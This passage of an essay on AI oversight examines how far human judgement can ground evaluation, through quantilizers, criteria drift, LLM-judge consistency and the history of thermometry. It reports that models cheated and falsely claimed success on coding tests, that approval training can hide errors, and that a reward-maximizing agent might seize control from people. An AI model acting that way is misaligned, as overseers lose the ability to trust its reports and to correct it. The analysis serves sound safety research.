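A second design in Demski's series *Pointing at Normativity* was meant to fix the last two difficulties, but it made another one clearer. If a fraction $c$ of the safe set is catastrophic, picking from the top fraction $q$ gives a catastrophe with probability at most $c/q$. If $c$ is one in a million and $q$ is 1%, this limit is one in 10,000. If each further round multiplies the limit by 100, it rises to one in 100 after two rounds and to 1 after three, when it no longer rules anything out. Later rounds may get better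 at detecting catastrophes, but Demski had no argument that they would improve fast enough, and began to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. Neither design is a working system that meets all the requirements.

In a 2021 review, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman found none of the agenda's ways of handling the regress satisfying, though they accepted that a research agenda doesn't have to solve its own problems. Learning what people really mean by their feedback just restates the difficulty if no feedback is fully reliable. Merging all the levels into one learner works only if the levels together contain a finite amount to learn. A system that accepts feedback about itself stops the regress, but the result depends heavily on its starting assumptions, and two such systems could reach different conclusions.

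Demski's designs start from human feedback, but human judgement isn't the final criterion. The chain of quantilizers can settle into many stable states, some of them harmful, and the feedback people give at the start helps determine which one it reaches. In the second design, the first stage takes all human feedback literally, and later stages may reinterpret it.

One researcher doubted that people could give good feedback at the higher levels, because people thinking abstractly often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case, and suggested that a system with a reasonable grasp of what it means to be helpful might be good enough. Demski replied that the system only needs to be able to accept high-level feedback, not to depend on it, and that advice about reasoning, such as to take uncertainty into account, applies at many levels. Where people lose track, he thought the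 system should estimate what they would say if they had more working memory. But that estimate is hard to check, because the people checking it would have the same limited memory.

The same discussion raised a dilemma. If early feedback shapes how the system reads later feedback, an early mistake could make it ignore every correction. If it doesn't, the system can't get better at reading feedback. Demski suggested keeping all feedback in one pool and restarting training whenever people add to it. Each run would begin with a literal reading of the whole pool and then refine it in stages. This prevents an old misreading from blocking new feedback, but it requires training from scratch many times.

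A later entry in the series gives a more specific reason to give feedback on a system's reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a system may come to treat whatever earns reward as good. No reward can count against that idea, so a trainer who controls only the rewards can't remove it. Demski argues that trainers need a way to reject any idea inside the system directly. They would also have to recognize the bad ideas, which again depends on their judgement.

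### How reliable people are as graders

If human judgement is only an instrument, developers can ask how good it is. One problem is that graders change their standards as they work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers choose automatic checks for a language model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each, either as code or as instructions for an AI judge. The developer grades a sample of outputs, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those grades.

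This assumes that the developer knows what to look for before grading. Shankar and colleagues found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading also helps them work out their criteria. They call this *criteria drift*. Some criteria depended on the outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them down in advance.

Drift can affect the choice of a reward model. Suppose the chatbot team's labellers changed their standard after the first 200 of the 500 comparisons, and the old and new standards give different labels 15% of the time. A reward model that follows the new standard perfectly would not match 30 of the early labels and would score 94%. The lost 6 points are twice the gap between reward models B and C. The team could avoid this by having people relabel the early comparisons at the end.

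Some drift is an improvement. A labeller who notices invented sources after reading 50 answers and starts to penalize them has learned something. A user who has talked to a flattering chatbot for months and now expects praise may have changed for the worse. Both appear in the data only as a change in labels. To tell them apart, the team has to ask why the labels changed, and whether the person would still defend the new standard after learning what caused it.

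People also disagree with one another. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) call human labels an unreliable gold standard and propose testing AI judges for consistency instead. Their test has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders and should prefer the same answer both times. The test also counts how many verdicts would have to change for the judge's preferences to fit a single ranking. For instance, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one verdict must be wrong.

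The verdict depended on the order of the answers this often:

| Judge | Answers from models of varied ability | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14% | 44% |
| People | 15% | 33% |

The human figures came from 20 graduate students and a sample of 50 questions. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people, so the human figures measure how often two people disagree, while the model figures measure how often one model contradicts itself. One person who saw both orders might be much more consistent.

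Human labels are still useful with this much disagreement. If people are equally accurate, make independent errors and are right more often than not, the calculation used for two AI judges shows that people who agree on 67% of comparisons are each right about 79% of the time, leaving ties aside. A majority of five would then be right about 93% of the time. That figure would be lower if people tended to make the same mistakes.

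Consistency has the opposite weakness. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would get an almost perfect score, as would one that always prefers the worse answer. Like an alarm based on disagreement, the test can show that a judge is wrong but not that it is right. To show that consistent judges also tend to be accurate, Feng and colleagues compared 13 models' inconsistency with their error on two benchmarks and found rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.89. But one of the benchmarks, LLMBar, gets its correct answers from people, so the evidence for replacing human labels still rests partly on them.

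Rewarding consistency could also discourage useful changes in a judge's criteria. When models wrote a list of criteria for each question and applied it to every pair of answers, their reversals fell by 16%. But a fixed list prevents a judge from adding a criterion when an answer reveals an unexpected problem.

### How thermometers improved without a true one

It may seem circular to use human labels to test a method that then exposes faults in those labels. In *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher Hasok Chang (2004) shows that scientists did something similar when measuring temperature. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to know the true temperature at each point, but they could measure it only with thermometers that relied on the same kind of assumption.

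Temperature measurement began with bodily sensation. People could feel that boiling water was hotter than ice, and early instruments matched such obvious judgements. People then used the instruments to correct their sensations. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to one that has been in hot water, but an instrument gives the same reading in both cases. People accepted the correction because the instruments had matched their clearest sensations and made better sense of the cases where sensations conflicted.

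In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that thermometers of a reliable type should at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air thermometers. His test didn't prove that they were right, and later scientists corrected them using the theory of thermodynamics.

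Chang calls this gradual self-correction *epistemic iteration*. It is a good reply to the first premise of the regress argument, because people trusted sensation enough to start the process without a prior check, and later stopped letting it overrule the instruments it had helped to establish. Human labels could play the same role in establishing AI judges. People might trust a judge because it agrees with them in clear cases, and later let it correct them in harder ones.

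Mercury, however, behaves the same whichever thermometer scientists prefer, whereas training a chatbot against a judge changes the chatbot and may destroy the agreement that made the judge trustworthy. Scientists could also check temperature in many independent ways, because it appears in many physical laws, but there are fewer such ways to check whether advice was wise. And good advice, unlike temperature, depends partly on what people want, so a judge can't overrule them about everything.

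### Tests, proofs and bankruptcies

Some chains seem to stop without any human judgement. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a proof checker accepts a proof or rejects it. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* makes a broader case for such endings, describing systems with a fast inner learner, which may be misguided, and a slow outer measure such as death, bankruptcy or reproductive fitness. A company's managers can follow a bad internal metric for years, but if the company loses enough money, it will close without anyone having to judge the metric.

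These outcomes can be better measures than human judgement, since a confident style can't get an invalid proof past a proof checker or pay a company's debts. But they don't determine what the goal should be. Bankruptcy is the right final test only for someone who wants companies to survive, because it removes companies that lose money, including some that do a lot of good, and spares profitable companies that harm their customers.

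A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether the statement captures the question they wanted to answer. If a mathematician means to ask about all whole numbers but accidentally writes a condition that only even numbers meet, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Similarly, software can pass all its tests and still fail in a case that users care about but the tests leave out. Someone has to choose the statement, the tests or the outcomes, just as the user's goal determines which measurements count in Silver and Sutton's plan for learning from experience.

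People can often decide once what to check and leave the rest to the checker, as with a normative assumption. They may also choose better after seeing some results, which is another case of criteria drift. The chain then includes both people, who decide what to check, and a mechanical process that checks it.

Slow outer measures are also usable only when the failures they depend on are survivable. Evolution and markets work through large numbers of failures, each of which leaves most of the population intact. A developer can't use the same method to find out whether a powerful AI system would cause a catastrophe.

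### Research that is hard to check

The difficulty is greatest when no safe outcome can settle a question and human judgement is also unreliable, as in some research on AI alignment. Joe Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) distinguishes kinds of research by how people can evaluate them. In "number-go-up" research, success is a better score on a metric. "Normal science" relies on experiments, which experts still have to interpret. Conceptual research, such as an argument about how a future system's goals might develop, often has neither a metric nor a decisive experiment. Anthropic's agents were doing number-go-up research when they raised the performance gap recovered to 0.97.

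Among tasks that lack clear criteria for success, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes those that are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, from those in which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its historical example of flawed judgement is the aether, a substance that most 19th-century physicists believed carried light, although no evidence supported it. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected the mistake.

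They doubt that alignment research can rely on such corrections. In the plan they examine, AI agents help assess whether the next generation of agents is safe, and people release it if the assessment is good enough. That generation then helps assess the one after it. If an assessment is too optimistic, people could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error, even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work.

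Training agents on human approval may make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors and reviewers can spot 80 of them. If training removes exactly those 80, the reports are much better, but reviewers can't find any of the remaining 20. A clean review is then much weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Today's models still make many errors that people can catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

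Combining correct studies can also produce a wrong conclusion. Suppose each of three studies has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system. If the studies are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. But if half of each study's 10% comes from a shared assumption, such as that the system behaves normally when tested, the chance is about 5%. Someone who overlooked the shared assumption would underestimate the risk fifty-fold, even if every study reported its own uncertainty correctly. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AIs do the research, because they share weights and training data and can produce far more studies than people can compare.

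They see two ways forward. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can judge well and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, or they could break hard tasks into parts that people can judge. Both start from human judgement where it works best. Neither yet has a good way to confirm that the results on hard tasks are right, and the second also still lacks a good way to combine correlated evidence.

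AI judges don't currently seem ready to replace human judges. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between the two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test (November 2026), two newer models scored close to chance and another scored below it.

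With only 92 pairs, even 60% is weak evidence of skill. A model guessing at random would score at least that high about 4% of the time, and the best of ten such models would do so about a third of the time. The 17-point gap between the best model and people is more than three standard errors, if the estimate for people is accurate. But TASTE measures agreement with experts, so it can't show whether the experts were right. If they share a mistaken view of which research is promising, a model that avoids the mistake will lose points for disagreeing with them.

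### Authority when judgement is poor

People may keep the authority to decide even where they judge poorly, but that authority doesn't follow from the claim that their preferences define the target. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that knows a person's true reward function and wants to maximize it. If the person's own choices would achieve 8 points out of a possible 10, and the agent could achieve all 10 by taking control, then the agent maximizes the reward by overriding the person. They conclude that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person.

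A designer who wants people to stay in charge therefore has to add this as a separate requirement. Staying in charge could be part of what people value, since many would accept slightly worse results to make their own decisions. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework doesn't yet capture self-determination, and a system that has to infer how much people value it may be wrong. A rule that people can always stop the system would protect them from some of these mistakes, but it would also let them make their own.

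Exercising authority also requires less human judgement than measurement does. A developer can refuse to launch a system because the evidence for its safety is too weak, without knowing that the system is dangerous. OpenAI could have held back the GPT-4o update because its testers were uneasy, even though they hadn't identified the problem. A convincing but wrong assessment is more dangerous than an inconclusive one, because it removes the developer's reason to refuse.
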